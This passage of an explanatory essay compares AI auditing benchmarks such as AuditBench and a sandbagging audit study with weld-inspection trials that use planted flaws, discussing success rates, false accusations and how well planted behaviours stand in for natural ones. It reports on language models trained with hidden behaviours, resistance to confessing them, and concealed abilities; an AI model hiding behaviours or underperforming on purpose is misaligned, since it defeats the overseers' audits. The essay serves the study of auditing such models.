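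How the researchers planted the behaviour affected the agent's success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confession. PISC II had a similar result with its smooth, sharp-edged cracks. An auditor who practised on only one kind of planted flaw would misjudge how well the method works.

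Allowing ten guesses makes the success rates look better than they would in a real audit, where the developer would have to work out which of the ten accusations was true. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. Its one team of auditors, searching for models that concealed their abilities, correctly classified only one of five models and later two of five, and its errors included flagging harmless models. Any qualification test for AI auditors would need harmless models to measure false accusations, just as tests for inspectors include unflawed steel.

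Whoever plants the flaws also has to check them. Fong, of the American National Bureau of Standards, analysed a weld plate with fifteen implanted flaws after it had been cut up, and found that the method of making the cracks did not reliably produce the intended dimensions. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly confirmed that every model showed its planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did. But they did not remove Llama's existing quirks, so an agent might be marked wrong for reporting a real fault that nobody had planted.

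Cutting a plate open also shows how many flaws it has. The closest equivalent for a language model is tools that read its internal state, and in AuditBench these helped auditors less than the best tools that looked only at the model's output. Auditors therefore know about the flaw they planted but not about all the others.

It is also uncertain how well a planted behaviour represents one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small and readable part of the model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than a natural one. In PISC II, the organisers compared echoes from their artificial sharp cracks with echoes from real fatigue cracks, and found the artificial cracks a good basis for the test. To make a similar comparison, AI auditors would need models with confirmed, naturally arising faults.
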